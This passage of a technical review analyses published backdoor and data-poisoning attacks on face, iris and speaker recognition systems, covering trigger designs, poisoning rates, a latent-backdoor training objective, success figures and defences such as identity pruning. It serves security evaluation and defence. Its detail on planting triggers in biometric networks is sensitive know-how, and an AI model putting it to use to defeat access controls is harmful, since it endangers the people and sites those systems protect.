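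A tampered detector or liveness check can make a clean recognition network confuse two people partly because the trigger hides the face. The glasses cover the eyes, and MobileFaceNet, the clean recognition network in the table, matched different people wearing them in 62.5% of comparisons, against 3.4% without them. A small patch in the corner has no such effect. When it triggered a backdoor in the liveness check, strangers matched only 2.9% of the time and the survival rate was 1.2%. With no tampering in the detector or the recognition network, the wave alone made MobileFaceNet match strangers in about 90% of comparisons. With a better recognition network, the wave alone did so in 21.0%, and the tampered detector raised this to 97.1%. The detector's backdoor therefore contributes much more in some pipelines than in others.

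The survival rate also includes the detector and the liveness check only once. If enrolment uses the same automatic checks, the insider has to pass them too. Assuming the two passes are independent and each person tries once, the patch on the recognition network would succeed in 4.0% of cases (0.990² × 0.205² × 0.978) and the wave on the detector in 88.8%. Insiders can usually try again, so a limit on failed enrolment attempts would help.

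One recognition network with a backdoor performed normally on seven standard face datasets, but inside the pipeline it matched practically every face with every other, with or without the trigger. The researchers suspect that alignment leaves grey borders around the picture and that these borders activate the backdoor. An acceptance test of the assembled system with ordinary faces would have caught this at once. A harder dataset would also have caught it, since the network scored only 0.565 there for telling people apart, compared with 0.993 for the clean version and 0.5 for guessing.

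### A 96% rejection rate that is probably an acceptance rate

For the pipeline in the table, the revised paper lists a "false rejection rate" of 96.0% for the clean liveness network on faces without a trigger. If this were literally the false rejection rate, the check would reject nearly every live person, and the survival rates would have little meaning.

This is almost certainly a labelling error. Whenever the liveness check was clean, Le Roux and colleagues ran the pipeline on live faces only. In the July 2025 version, the same column is headed "false acceptance rate" and averages 89.8% over all pipelines. The revised tables list 96.0%, 94.4%, 85.4% and 83.6% for the four pairings of detector and liveness network, which average 89.85%. The text also attributes the drop from 89.8% to 25.9% for one of the patch-like triggers to the liveness check stopping the attack, which makes sense only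 if the numbers are shares of faces let through. The clean network therefore accepted 96% of live people and wrongly rejected 4%.

The liveness checks in the test were weak and don't represent those used at a border well. When the liveness check was the tampered part, the researchers used fake faces, and the column shows how many passed without any trigger. Depending on the backdoor, between 7.9% and 21.0% passed with one liveness design and between 10.7% and 32.5% with the other. The researchers name the liveness networks as one of the main limits of their work. They used simple two-way classifiers because the best methods and data in industry are private.

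The matching threshold also looks loose. The revised tables label the last clean error rate as false rejection too, but it must be the false match rate, because the network that matched everybody with everybody has 99.6% in that column. In the worked pipeline, about 3.7% of strangers matched without a trigger, and the figure ranged from 0.7% to 14% with other recognition networks. A gate set for one false match in 1,000 would be much stricter. It is unclear how far the survival rates would fall at that setting. It might reject many strangers who match because glasses hide their eyes, but still accept embeddings that a backdoor has pushed close together.

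### How few poisoned faces are enough

Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate step by step, using the patch trigger and MobileFaceNet. At a rate of 0.0005, or about 2,900 of the 5.8 million training pictures, the network still learned the backdoor, and strangers with the trigger matched in at least 99.5% of comparisons on every test collection. At 0.0001, or about 580 pictures, the attack success rate was between 0.4% and 4.2%, so the backdoor had not formed.

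The researchers suggest that the failure occurs because the network forgets what it has learned about the trigger between one poisoned picture and the next. The network trains on batches of 1,024 pictures and adjusts its weights after each batch. A poisoned picture appears about once in two batches at the higher rate and about once in ten at the lower rate. If the researchers are right, the boundary depends on batch size as well as the number of poisoned pictures, and a developer who trains with larger batches could be easier to attack.

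Chen's group needed only about 50 poisoned pictures, a slightly lower poisoning rate than the one that failed here. This difference is consistent with Voth and colleagues' findings, but it does not prove that open-set networks are harder to poison, because Chen's group used a different network, data and training.

Based on this result, Le Roux and colleagues recommend a simple precaution, which is to train on many identities and limit the number of pictures of each. In the usual form of the attack, all the poisoned pictures carry the name of one person from the training set. That person would have some 2,900 extra pictures, compared with an average of 68 per person in this training set. An attacker might get around the limit by spreading the poisoned pictures over several names, but Le Roux and colleagues did not test this.

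Poisoning with correctly labelled images was less reliable. With the patch on up to 30% of one person's pictures, MobileFaceNet did not learn the backdoor, and the survival rate was 0.8%. A larger, mask-shaped pattern did work with correct labels, and its survival rate was 19.6%, practically the same as with false labels.

### Master faces

A "master face" backdoor is meant to remove the attacker's need for an insider by making anyone with the trigger match people who enrolled normally. To train one, Le Roux and colleagues added the trigger to pictures of many people and shuffled the names attached to them, hoping the network would treat triggered faces as similar to everyone's.

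The backdoor attacks succeeded at most 15.2% of the time, with the wave pattern on the weakest of the five face recognition networks, and never more than 1.5% of the time on the most accurate one. Guo, Tondi and Barni had succeeded with such a backdoor in 2021, but in a siamese network, which learns from pairs of faces. The networks in this study are trained to separate their representations of different people by a wide margin.

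Geometry suggests why that makes a master face hard. Suppose that the embeddings e₁, …, eₖ of k people all have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, as those of strangers roughly do in 512 dimensions. For any other embedding v of length 1,

(v · e₁)² + … + (v · eₖ)² ≤ 1.

If v matches all k people at a similarity threshold t, each term is at least t², so k × t² ≤ 1 and k can be at most 1/t². With a threshold of 0.5, one face could match at most four people, regardless of gallery size. Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles, and a badly trained network places them closer together, which fits the finding that the weakest network was the most vulnerable. This limit does not apply to the insider's attack because that attack only has to bring triggered faces close to one another.

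Even a few matches could be enough when the system searches a large gallery, since any identity will do for the attacker. The researchers did not measure this. They found that several of the failed master-face networks worked well with an insider, so a failed attempt at this attack can still leave a usable backdoor.

### The same trick with a clean network

The adversarial pattern attack from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* requires no tampering with a network, but it also needs an insider at enrolment. In the pipeline shown in the table, it reached 0.976 × 0.249 × 0.971 = 23.6%, slightly more than the 19.8% for a patch on a tampered recognition network. The average over all 20 pipelines was 24.3%. Le Roux and colleagues computed the pattern on four other recognition networks, so the attacker does not need a copy of the network used at the gate.

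For an attacker who already has an insider, a backdoor in the recognition network therefore adds little, so buying networks from a trusted source does not remove the danger for the operator. The backdoor's main advantage is a smaller trigger. The patch covered under 2% of the face picture, while the adversarial pattern has to be much larger. Supervised enrolment addresses both attacks. An official who photographs the applicant without glasses, stickers or masks keeps wearable triggers out of the database, as long as the official knows that an odd accessory matters.

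A passport gate uses the photograph in the passport's chip as the enrolled picture, so the insider's passport photograph would have to contain the trigger, and the attacker would have to carry that passport. A site where a colleague takes the enrolled picture with a webcam is much more exposed.

Software that checks picture quality at enrolment may be of little help. In an early test by Le Roux and colleagues, such a check, added to one pipeline, accepted 90.3% of live faces with the patch. They report a survival rate of 51.3% with the check and 19.8% without it. An additional filter cannot let more of the same faces through, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, and only the 90.3% acceptance figure is informative.

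### A sticky note in front of a camera

Most of these results come from triggers pasted into digital pictures. For a physical test, Le Roux and colleagues photographed a beige sticky note at different angles and used the photographs to train a backdoor into MobileFaceNet. Ten people held such a note in front of a webcam on nine occasions over two days. Among pictures taken on the same day, about 70% of the pairs of different people got through the pipeline and matched. The rate fell to about 20% for pictures taken on different days, which the researchers attributed to changed conditions such as lighting.

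The lower number is more realistic, because an insider would normally enrol days or months before anyone uses his identity. It is still high for a door that allows several attempts. But neither percentage is precise, because ten people make only 45 different pairs and there were just over 50 comparisons a day. The trigger was also easy to spoil, failing when fingers hid two of the note's edges or when somebody had scribbled on it.

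The detector attacks gave quite different results in front of the camera. With the landmark shift, the landmarks flickered between right and wrong positions, and the researchers could not calculate a survival rate. Face generation worked reliably with a pattern printed on paper, and they report survival above 95% if the insider and the attacker both show the same print. The database then holds an embedding of the paper, and anyone who looked at the enrolment picture with the detector's box drawn on it would see that the box was not around a face.

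### Poisoned liveness checks

The survival rate understates the danger from a backdoor in the liveness check, because it measures only whether two different people match. An attacker could instead hold up a printed photograph of an enrolled employee with the trigger on it, and the recognition network would correctly match the photograph to the employee. The liveness check is meant to stop this, but a backdoored one in the pipeline above passed 43.3% of fakes with a patch and 86.6% with the glasses. Le Roux and colleagues write that their working attacks need an insider. That is true of the impersonation they measured, but this simpler fraud would not need an insider to enrol anything.

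The pipeline weakened these backdoors too. A trigger computed to excite one unit in the liveness network, following Liu and colleagues, fooled that network every time when it was tested alone. In the full pipelines, an average of only 14.5% of fakes with the trigger passed, perhaps because alignment blurs the trigger's fine detail.

Researchers at Tohoku University in Japan studied poisoning of the liveness check in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*. Their trigger was a particular fake, for example one person's face on a phone screen. They extracted the features of this fake and hid them in photographs of live people, which looked almost unchanged and kept the correct label "live". A liveness network trained on these photographs may accept this fake as live while still rejecting other fakes.

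The results depended heavily on the data and the network:

| Collection of faces | Liveness network | Share of live pictures poisoned | Average error before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, trained on prints and tested on screens | STDN | 50% | 12.68% → 19.06% | 100% |
| SiW, varied poses and expressions | PatchNet | 60% | 2.56% → 1.98% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, new cameras | PatchNet | 80% | 8.37% → 8.00% | 43.33% |

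This attack replaced at least half of the live pictures, whereas recognition networks learned a backdoor from one poisoned picture in 2,000. Someone who slips a few files into a collection could not replace that many, but the company that supplies the whole collection could. The researchers describe the error in the first row as almost unchanged, but it rose by half, and an operator who knew the expected figure would probably notice. The second row is more worrying, because the poisoned network made fewer errors than the clean one and accepted the chosen fake every time.

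Each collection had a single trigger picture, and the researchers did not connect the liveness check to a recognition network. To use the attack at a real door, the chosen fake would have to show someone with access, so the attacker would have to choose this victim before training. The same restriction made the early attacks on recognition networks a poor fit for open-set systems.

### Removing the identities learned too fast

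Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a recognition network learns a poisoned identity sooner than a clean one, because the trigger varies little while pictures of a real person vary in pose, light and age. Their defence, early identity pruning, uses this difference. The developer records how well the network recognises each person in the training set and, after every 500 batches, removes the person it recognises best, until ten have been removed. In experiments with five recognition network designs, the poisoned identity was among those removed. The network then unlearned the backdoor, and the attack success rate was zero after 3,000 batches.

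The method wrongly removed nine people out of tens of thousands from the training data, but the resulting networks were about as accurate as normally trained ones. Implementers should follow the description in the text, because the printed algorithm deletes the person with the lowest accuracy instead of the highest.

Only whoever trains the network can use this defence, and only when training starts from scratch. It does not help an operator who buys finished weights or an integrator who adapts a network that already contains the backdoor. It also does not cover the recognition backdoors in the researchers' main experiments, which they planted by further training clean networks. An attacker who knows of the defence might choose a trigger that is harder to learn, or poison more than ten identities, and the researchers report no test against such an attacker. Another proposal, model pairing,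 compares the embeddings of several networks at the gate, so a buyer can use it too, but at least one of the networks must be clean.

For the detector, the July 2025 version recommends running several independent detectors over the training pictures and discarding any picture whose recorded boxes or landmarks disagree with their results. This defence is well suited to the two detector attacks because both depend on false annotations, which either mark a face that is not there or put landmarks in the wrong place. Like pruning, it requires access to the training data, which a supplier may refuse to provide.

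## Iris recognition

Iris recognition identifies people by the texture of the coloured ring around the pupil. India uses it in its national identity system, Aadhaar, which had about 1.34 billion holders in March 2026, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026). Enrolment staff scan both irises, all ten fingerprints and the face, but for children under five they only photograph the face. The system compares each newcomer's biometrics with those already in the database and issues a number only if it finds no match, according to the *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) of UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar. Banks and public bodies have been able to check identities by iris since May 2013. The government has declared the central database a "protected system", a legal status for computers on which India's critical information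 infrastructure depends.

Iris scans probably account for about 18 billion of the roughly 180 billion identity checks that Aadhaar had handled by the end of March 2026. This estimate is based on UIDAI's *Identity & Digital Frontiers*, which puts the biometric share of all checks at 62% and divides that share into 81%, 16% and 3%. UIDAI (2025) had counted 2.13 billion face checks by August 2025, a number that fits only the 3%. If fingerprints make up the 81%, iris scans are the remaining 16%.

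In the Gulf, border control uses iris recognition alongside face recognition. GDRFA-Dubai, the emirate's residency directorate, has installed 122 smart gates that use both methods at Dubai's airports. LBC's *Dubai Airport trials AI border checks that clear passengers in 3.4 seconds* reports that more than 26 million passengers went through the smart gates in 2025, but that figure does not separate irises from faces. Newer systems in the region rely on faces. Biometric Update's *Abu Dhabi launches biometric Smart Corridor to ease airport journeys* (2026) describes a corridor that replaces gates and recognises travellers' faces as they walk through. *Middle East airports accelerate end-to-end biometric passenger journeys* (2026), also from Biometric Update, reports a face recognition system at more than 700 points in Qatar's main airport. Elsewhere, iris readers control entry to guarded premises,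 and *EMIRIS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists bank cash machines among their uses.

### The iris code

The classic method, which the Cambridge computer scientist John Daugman published in 1993, needs no neural network. A camera photographs the eye from close by in near-infrared light, which shows the texture even of dark brown irises. In a step called segmentation, software finds the edges of the pupil and the iris and marks any parts that eyelids, lashes or reflections hide. It then unrolls the ring-shaped iris into a rectangle of fixed size, so that a wider pupil has little effect. Filters shaped like small waves measure where light and dark bands lie at many points of the rectangle. Each measurement gives two bits, and all the bits together form the 2,048-bit iris code.

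To compare two codes, the system computes their Hamming distance, the share of usable bits that differ:

HD = (usable bits that differ) / (bits usable in both codes).

Here is an invented example with 12 bits, in which eyelashes hide the last two:

| Picture | Code | Differences in the first ten bits | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled iris | 1011001011 01 | | |
| Same iris, later | 1010001011 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
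| Another person's iris | 0010100010 01 | 5 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.33, the system accepts the second picture and rejects the third. Bits from different irises agree about half the time, so the distances between strangers' codes cluster around 0.5. For n independent bits, the standard deviation of the distance is √(0.25/n). Neighbouring bits in an iris code are correlated, and Daugman estimated that all 2,048 vary about as much as 249 independent bits would. That gives a standard deviation of 0.032, so a threshold of 0.33 is more than five standard deviations below the strangers' average. Few strangers' codes are that close by chance, so the method suits very large databases.

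### Which steps can hold a backdoor

The filters are fixed formulas without trained weights, so nobody can train a backdoor into them, but other attacks are still possible. Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019) could not compute adversarial examples directly through the filters, so they trained a network to imitate the iris code and computed the examples on that network (*Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*).

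A product that uses iris codes may still contain neural networks in other steps. *Robust Iris Segmentation with Deep CNNs* (2026) uses one to find the iris in difficult pictures, such as those of nearly closed eyes. Liveness checks often use networks too. Other products replace the filters with a network that turns the iris image into an embedding, as in face recognition.

| Step | Can it contain a network? | What a backdoor there might do |
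|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Yes | Outline the wrong area or hide most of the iris |
| Liveness check | Yes | Accept a fake eye |
| Description of the iris | Only if a network replaces the filters | Make a stranger's iris resemble the target's |
| Comparison | Normally not | None |

Even a segmentation network can affect who gets in. If it masked all but ten independent bits, two strangers' codes would have a (1 + 10 + 45 + 120)/1,024 chance, or about 17%, of differing in three bits or fewer and so matching at a threshold of 0.33. No one has demonstrated this as an attack, but the calculation is a good reason for a system to refuse any comparison with too few usable bits.

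A buyer has to ask the vendor what method each step of iris recognition uses, because they cannot assume that the reader uses Daugman's filters. The Indian ministry, for example, describes Aadhaar's face authentication as based on machine learning but does not describe the iris method.

### A backdoor for someone the network does not know yet

A developer with few iris pictures can adapt a pre-trained network, which is called transfer learning. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, studied how a backdoor could pass from the pre-trained network, the "teacher", to the adapted one, the "student". The student starts as a copy of the teacher with a new last layer, which has an output for each person the developer wants to recognise. The developer trains the last layer, or the last few, and usually keeps the weights of the earlier ones fixed.

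Because the customer discards the teacher model's last layer, Yao and colleagues linked the trigger to an inner layer instead. They called the result a latent backdoor.

In their iris scenario, a company plans to control entry to its building by iris, and the attacker knows one person who will have access. He starts with a public network that recognises celebrities' faces and temporarily retrains it on irises, including a few pictures of this target. He computes a trigger pattern that makes the inner layer respond to other people's irises much as it responds to the target's. Then he adjusts the weights to minimise

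error on clean pictures + λ × D(h(x̃), h_target).

Here h(x̃) is the inner layer's output for a picture with the trigger, h_target is its typical output for the target, D measures the difference between the two, and λ sets the weight of that difference. Finally, the attacker restores the original last layer, with its list of celebrities, and offers the network as a good basis for iris recognition.

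At this point the backdoor has no effect because the teacher has no output for the target, so even a tester who had the trigger could not make the teacher identify him. The customer activates the backdoor by training a student that includes the target, even if all of the customer's own training data is clean. The student's new last layer learns to output the target's name when the inner layer produces the numbers typical of him, and the trigger makes the inner layer produce similar numbers for anyone's picture.

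The attack works only if the tampered layers stay frozen. If the attacker matched the outputs at layer Kₜ and the customer freezes the first K layers, this requires Kₜ ≤ K. The later layers then receive almost the same numbers for a triggered picture as for the target, so they can hardly separate the two, however the customer trains them. The attacker has some influence over K, because publishers of pre-trained networks commonly recommend which layers to freeze. Tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested retraining only the last layer.

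### The iris experiments

The teacher in the iris experiments was VGG-Face, a 16-layer face recognition network. The researchers took 16,000 pictures of 1,000 people from CASIA, a public iris collection. The student had to recognise 520 of these people. The attacker used pictures of the other 480 and three pictures of one target among the 520 to plant the backdoor in layer 15. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner that covered 4% of the picture. Transfer learning changed only the last layer.

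For a more practical test, the researchers built a student model from 160 pictures that eight volunteers had taken of their own irises with their phones. For the attacker's five pictures of the target, the researchers cropped the iris from portraits on the web.

| Student network | Attacker's pictures of the target | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 people, CASIA | 3 | 100% | 90.8% |
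| 520 people, CASIA | 1 | 78.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 volunteers, phone pictures | 5 | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| 8 volunteers, phone pictures | 1 | 77.1% | 97.7% |

A student model built from a clean teacher model correctly recognised 90.4% of the pictures of the 520 people, so the backdoor did no visible harm to accuracy. Pictures of only 32 people besides the target were enough for the attack to succeed 100% of the time. The method also succeeded every time on public collections of faces and traffic signs, although the face student model's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 97.4% to 91.8%.

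Planting the backdoor at layer 14 also worked for irises, but success rates were much lower at earlier layers. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the very large number of values in those layers, and they expect that an attacker with more data and computing power could plant the backdoor there more successfully.

Because of that limit, the customer can remove the backdoor by retraining enough layers. In a face recognition test with the backdoor in layer 14, the attack success rate fell to 0% when training changed any earlier layer. But customers usually choose transfer learning because they have few pictures, and retraining many layers on so few lowers accuracy. Three other defences did worse in the same face experiments. *Neural Cleanse*, the detection method of Wang and colleagues, reconstructed a pattern quite unlike the real trigger. Removing little-used units from the student model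 eventually cut its accuracy to below 11.5%. Blurring the pictures brought the attack success rate below 20% only when accuracy had fallen below 65%.

### Would it work on a deployed reader?

The student models in these experiments chose from a fixed list of people, while deployed systems normally use open-set matching. This is a serious limitation, but the attack might still work on deployed systems because the latent backdoor acts on an inner layer, before the model assigns a name. If a vendor used that layer's output as the embedding, a picture with the trigger might match the target's stored embedding. The similarity would have to pass a strict threshold, though, whereas in the 520-person test the target's score only had to be the highest. Yao and colleagues did not measure how similar the embeddings were.

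The choice of a face network as teacher also limits how far the result applies, because a company that makes iris readers probably has its own iris images and less reason to start from a face network. Even without a backdoor, the student network was wrong about nearly one image in ten. That is too inaccurate for any access system, and accuracy tests of iris products set far stricter standards.

The volunteers' phones took photographs in visible light, while deployed readers use near-infrared cameras. This weakens the practical test more than the first test, which used CASIA's near-infrared pictures. The backdoor can therefore work on near-infrared pictures, but the only test with a target's pictures from another source used visible light. An attacker who copies portraits from the web might have trouble imitating what a near-infrared camera records, especially for dark eyes.

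Getting the trigger into the picture may be harder still. In the CASIA test, the trigger was a digital square in the corner of the image. Segmentation cuts out the iris and discards the corners, so this trigger would not reach a network that received only the unrolled ring. The attacker would need a pattern on the iris itself, such as a printed contact lens. Yao and colleagues describe no iris test with the trigger shown to a camera. *Outsmarting Biometric Imposters* (2024) describes an attack scenario in which an electronic-paper display under near-infrared light shows an iris picture to the reader's camera. Such a display could presumably carry a trigger as well, but it would have to pass the liveness check.

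The attacker also has to choose the target before the customer builds the system. He can guess several targets, but in a test with politicians' faces the success rate fell to 60% with nine targets. An insider who enrols with the trigger would not have to guess. This method worked in open-set face recognition, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on irises.

### Little evidence since 2019

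There are still few studies of iris backdoors, and more recent work mostly covers related problems. *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training* (2023) describes an attack that interfered with the training of iris networks and lowered the probability they gave to their answers by about 15 to 25%, but it degraded the networks generally and did not use a trigger. *SecureGaze* (2025) deals with backdoors in networks that estimate where a person is looking, for instance to monitor a driver's attention, but do not identify the person.

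Published backdoor experiments on iris liveness checks are also hard to find, although these checks may suit a latent backdoor better than recognition does. They must reject printed eyes, artificial eyes, patterned contact lenses and replayed videos, the main fakes described in *Synthesizing Iris Images using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024). *AutoSIGHT* (2025) adds images of dead people's irises and lists fine-tuning general image networks as one way to detect fakes. *SpectraIrisPAD* (2025) and *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) both apply vision foundation models, large image networks trained for general use, to this task. Keeping the layers taken from such a model frozen meets the condition for a latent backdoor.

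A liveness check also sorts pictures into a short, fixed list of classes, typically "live" and "fake", so the open-set objection does not apply. The attacker would not have to guess whom the customer will enrol either, because he could use pictures of any living eyes for the "live" class. Tampered liveness checks for faces accepted fakes that carried the trigger, but this has not been tested for iris checks.

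Attackers could also plant a backdoor through poisoned training pictures. Developers traditionally photograph living volunteers and physical fakes, but *Privacy-Safe Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (Mitcheff, Tinsley and Czajka, 2024) proposes training on synthetic pictures of both kinds, which removes real people's identities from the data. A developer who buys such pictures has to trust whoever built the generator, since a tampered generator could add a trigger to the pictures it labels "live".

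## Voice recognition

Neural networks perform two tasks with speech. Speaker recognition identifies who is talking, and banks, call centres and remote-access services use it to check identities. Speech recognition identifies the words, which lets drivers and control-room operators give spoken commands. A backdoor could let a stranger pass as a customer in a speaker recognition system, or make a machine controlled by speech recognition carry out a command that nobody gave.

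Banks are the most visible users of speaker recognition. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) names JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and TD Bank, and reports that the Bank of Ireland made a €34 million investment in 2024 and that voice identification handles about 11,000 customer calls a day. Telephone companies, government services and health care providers also use the technology. Much of this information comes from the press and vendors, because banks rarely publish their own audits, and it covers where speaker recognition is used rather than how well it resists attack. European regulators have questioned whether a voice alone is strong enough proof of identity for payments, and Kamel and colleagues see a shift towards using voice as one check among several.

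A backdoor in a voice-command system is more or less useful to an attacker depending on whether the system also checks who is speaking. If it obeys anyone, an attacker within earshot can say the command without a backdoor. A backdoor would still help him if people nearby would ignore the trigger or could not hear it, or if the backdoor made the system interpret an operator's "close" as "open". According to *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), Koffas and colleagues used ultrasound as a trigger against speech recognition, and other researchers used everyday background sounds. Some of this research used one-second recordings of fixed commands, so it is weak evidence about systems that transcribe free speech.

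### From a recording to a decision

Speaker verification checks whether a caller is who they claim to be. Recordings used in research commonly contain 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, which limits them to frequencies up to half that rate, or 8,000 Hz. A traditional telephone line passes roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, so a bank's system may receive much less of the voice than the networks in most experiments.

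Software then usually computes spectral features. It cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, for instance 25 milliseconds long with a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in each frequency band. A three-second recording would give 298 windows and, with 80 bands per window, 23,840 numbers. This grid of energies is called a spectrogram. It leaves out the phase, the point each frequency has reached in its cycle. Some networks use the sound wave itself instead.

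The network combines what it computes from all the windows into one embedding, whatever the length of the recording. Enrolment and comparison then work as they do for faces, except that the customer gives several voice samples. Some systems check callers during normal conversation, while others ask for a set phrase. Still others ask for a new phrase each time, which makes an old recording harder to reuse.

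A liveness check looks for signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker or speech synthesiser. One design detects the small pops that breath makes on a microphone. Kamel and colleagues describe an attack that added artificial pops to 20% of the training recordings and lowered the detector's accuracy from 69% to 14%. This was ordinary poisoning rather than a backdoor, and an acceptance test would have revealed the damage.

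### Sounds that serve as triggers

A trigger can be an added sound or a change to the attacker's own speech. Xiong and colleagues compared seven triggers on three speaker recognition networks and two speech datasets, poisoning 5% of the training data. They also used a program to estimate the quality of the altered speech. Unaltered speech scored 4.08.

| Trigger | Attack success rate in six tests | Estimated speech quality |
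|---|---|---|
| Raised pitch with a short masked tone | 99.8–100% | 1.29 |
| Changed speed | 92.6–99.9% | 3.53 |
| Group delay (small delays at some frequencies) | 94.7–99.7% | 4.03 |
| Fixed phase values | 65.3–99.1% | 3.92 |
| Phase copied from other speech | 59.4–95.7% | 3.98 |
| Rising and falling volume | 61.3–97.8% | 3.64 |
| Padding | 25.6–83.0% | 3.99 |

The most reliable trigger also had by far the worst quality score, 1.29. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes this trigger as imperceptible to listeners. An automatic score does not replace a listening test, but this one suggests that someone who played the poisoned recordings might well notice something wrong.

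Attackers can also train the network to treat a converted voice as the trigger. A program creates this voice by replacing the speaker's voice with someone else's while keeping the words. According to Kamel and colleagues, one such attack succeeded 99.94% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned, but did much worse when the voices in training and testing did not match. Another attack used emotional tone as the trigger and succeeded 98.9% of the time, but it required poisoning 5 to 10% of the data, and an angry customer might set it off by accident.

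All these triggers must still be present in the audio that reaches the network. Ultrasonic triggers, at roughly 18 to 22 kHz, are the most physically limited. Many microphones pick up such frequencies poorly, a recording sampled 16,000 times per second cannot represent them, and a telephone line removes them. Clicks can pass through a telephone line, but room noise may cover them and noise-suppression software may remove them. Phase triggers are fragile because echoes in a room alter phase, and speech compression, which is designed to keep what listeners can hear, may alter it too. Changes of speed or emotional tone should be preserved better, though ordinary speech varies in the same ways.

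### Up to fifty targets

In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used the clicks of everyday objects such as pens, keyboards and computer mice as backdoor triggers. Each click lasted 220 milliseconds and could come at any point in a recording. They trained the network to distinguish 5,994 people from VoxCeleb2, a large public collection of speech from online videos. For each target, they chose a separate group of 100 or 250 speakers, added a particular click to 20% of the group's recordings and relabelled these with the target's name.

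This first test was closed-set identification. With one target, poisoning 1,062 of 124,459 segments (0.85%) was enough for a 97.5% success rate. With 50 targets, the rate ranged from 45.7% to 95.04% depending on the target and the volume of the clicks, and the average was at most 69.1%. The 95.04% in the paper's abstract is therefore the result for the best target. The network's accuracy on normal speech fell by only about one percentage point, from 92.2%. But the attacker had to poison 16.6% of the segments, which probably only a data supplier could do.

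The network rarely confused the different clicks, even though they sound alike. When the researchers used the same click for 20 targets, the network identified the speaker as the intended person in only 5.1% of cases and as one of the other 19 in 94.7%. An attacker with a single click would almost always get through a door that any of the 20 may open.

It is less clear how loud the click has to be. With one target, the success rate rose from 84.8% at one end of the tested range to 93.3% at the other. Fortier and colleagues conclude that louder clicks work better, but by the definition they give, the clicks were quieter at the more successful end. They added all the clicks to sound files digitally and did not play any into a microphone.

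### Why verification is harder to attack

Verification is open-set, so the customer usually enrols after training has finished, as with face recognition. The attacker can therefore only link the trigger to a speaker in the training data and hope that the customer's voice is similar.

Simple geometry shows how much this costs him. Let t be the embedding of the training speaker, v that of the customer and x that of a recording with the trigger, all of length 1. If x · t = a and t · v = s, then

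x · v = as + c√(1 − a²)√(1 − s²).

Here c measures the agreement between the parts of x and v that are unrelated to t. Because an embedding has hundreds of numbers, c should be close to zero for unrelated voices, which leaves x · v ≈ a × s. Suppose the backdoor works well and a is 0.9. A customer whose similarity to the training speaker is 0.85 then scores about 0.77, and one whose similarity is 0.60 scores 0.54. With a threshold of 0.7 (an invented figure), the attacker could impersonate only the first.

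For each of the 20 targets in their network, Fortier and colleagues looked for the most similar voice among 1,211 newly enrolled people. The similarities were between 0.33 and 0.73, and most of the attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. For a second network, they chose the 20 most similar pairs of training speakers and enrolled people before training, with similarities of 0.75 to 0.98. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time for several people with a similarity above 0.80, but some failed even on very similar voices.

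Most enrolled people had no such double, as their closest match in the training data typically had a similarity of 0.50 to 0.70. The highest similarity was 0.98, high enough that the two voices might belong to one person listed under two names. If so, the result would be weak evidence about strangers. The researchers also set a fairly lenient threshold, near the equal error rate (about 2.4% without a backdoor), and the attack would probably succeed less often at a stricter one.

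Zhai and colleagues had earlier proposed a method intended to work without a known double. They divided the training speakers into groups with similar voices and gave each group its own trigger, so that at least one trigger might come close to the customer. Kamel and colleagues list a success rate of 63.5% with 15% of the data poisoned. The attacker may have to try up to 25 triggers one after another, which a limit on failed calls would prevent. Fortier's group could not get the method to work on VoxCeleb2.

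If an insider enrolled with the trigger, as in Le Roux and colleagues' attack on face recognition, the attacker could succeed without a similar voice. None of these click experiments included such an insider. The nearest equivalent in Mohammadi and colleagues' list of earlier attacks dates from 2024 and plays ultrasound during enrolment, so it depends heavily on the microphone.

### A trigger made of small delays

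The group-delay attack of Xiong and colleagues changes the timing of some frequencies in the attacker's speech. It uses an all-pass filter, which in theory leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged but delays some frequencies more than others. If φ(ω) is the change the filter makes to the phase at frequency ω, then

phase after filtering = original phase + φ(ω),

delay at frequency ω = −dφ/dω.

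The filter treats all recordings the same way, but the resulting phases differ because the speech differs. The published settings give a delay of about 12 milliseconds around 4,000 Hz and less than one millisecond at 3,000 Hz. People can still understand the speech easily, and a speech-to-text program's word error rate rose only from 6.48% to 6.73%. Two of the three networks work from spectral features. A 12-millisecond shift is slightly longer than the usual step between windows, which may explain how these networks can learn the trigger without direct access to the phase.

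The experiments used 251 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of English read aloud, and 251 from VoxCeleb1, which contains interviews. The attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on average across both collections and all three networks. Networks without the backdoor identified the speaker correctly in only 75 to 80% of the interview recordings, so the results on LibriSpeech, where accuracy was above 98%, are more relevant to a usable product. The backdoor changed accuracy on normal speech by at most 1.54 percentage points.

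The backdoor responds only to a close match of its trigger. Moving the centre of the delay from 4,000 Hz to 3,500 or 4,500 Hz reduced the success rate from 98.7% to about 1%. A tester who guessed the right kind of filter could therefore still miss the backdoor by choosing the wrong frequency. Reversing the filter disabled the trigger, but a defender would need to know the filter's settings to do this. *Neural Cleanse* failed to identify the backdoor's target.

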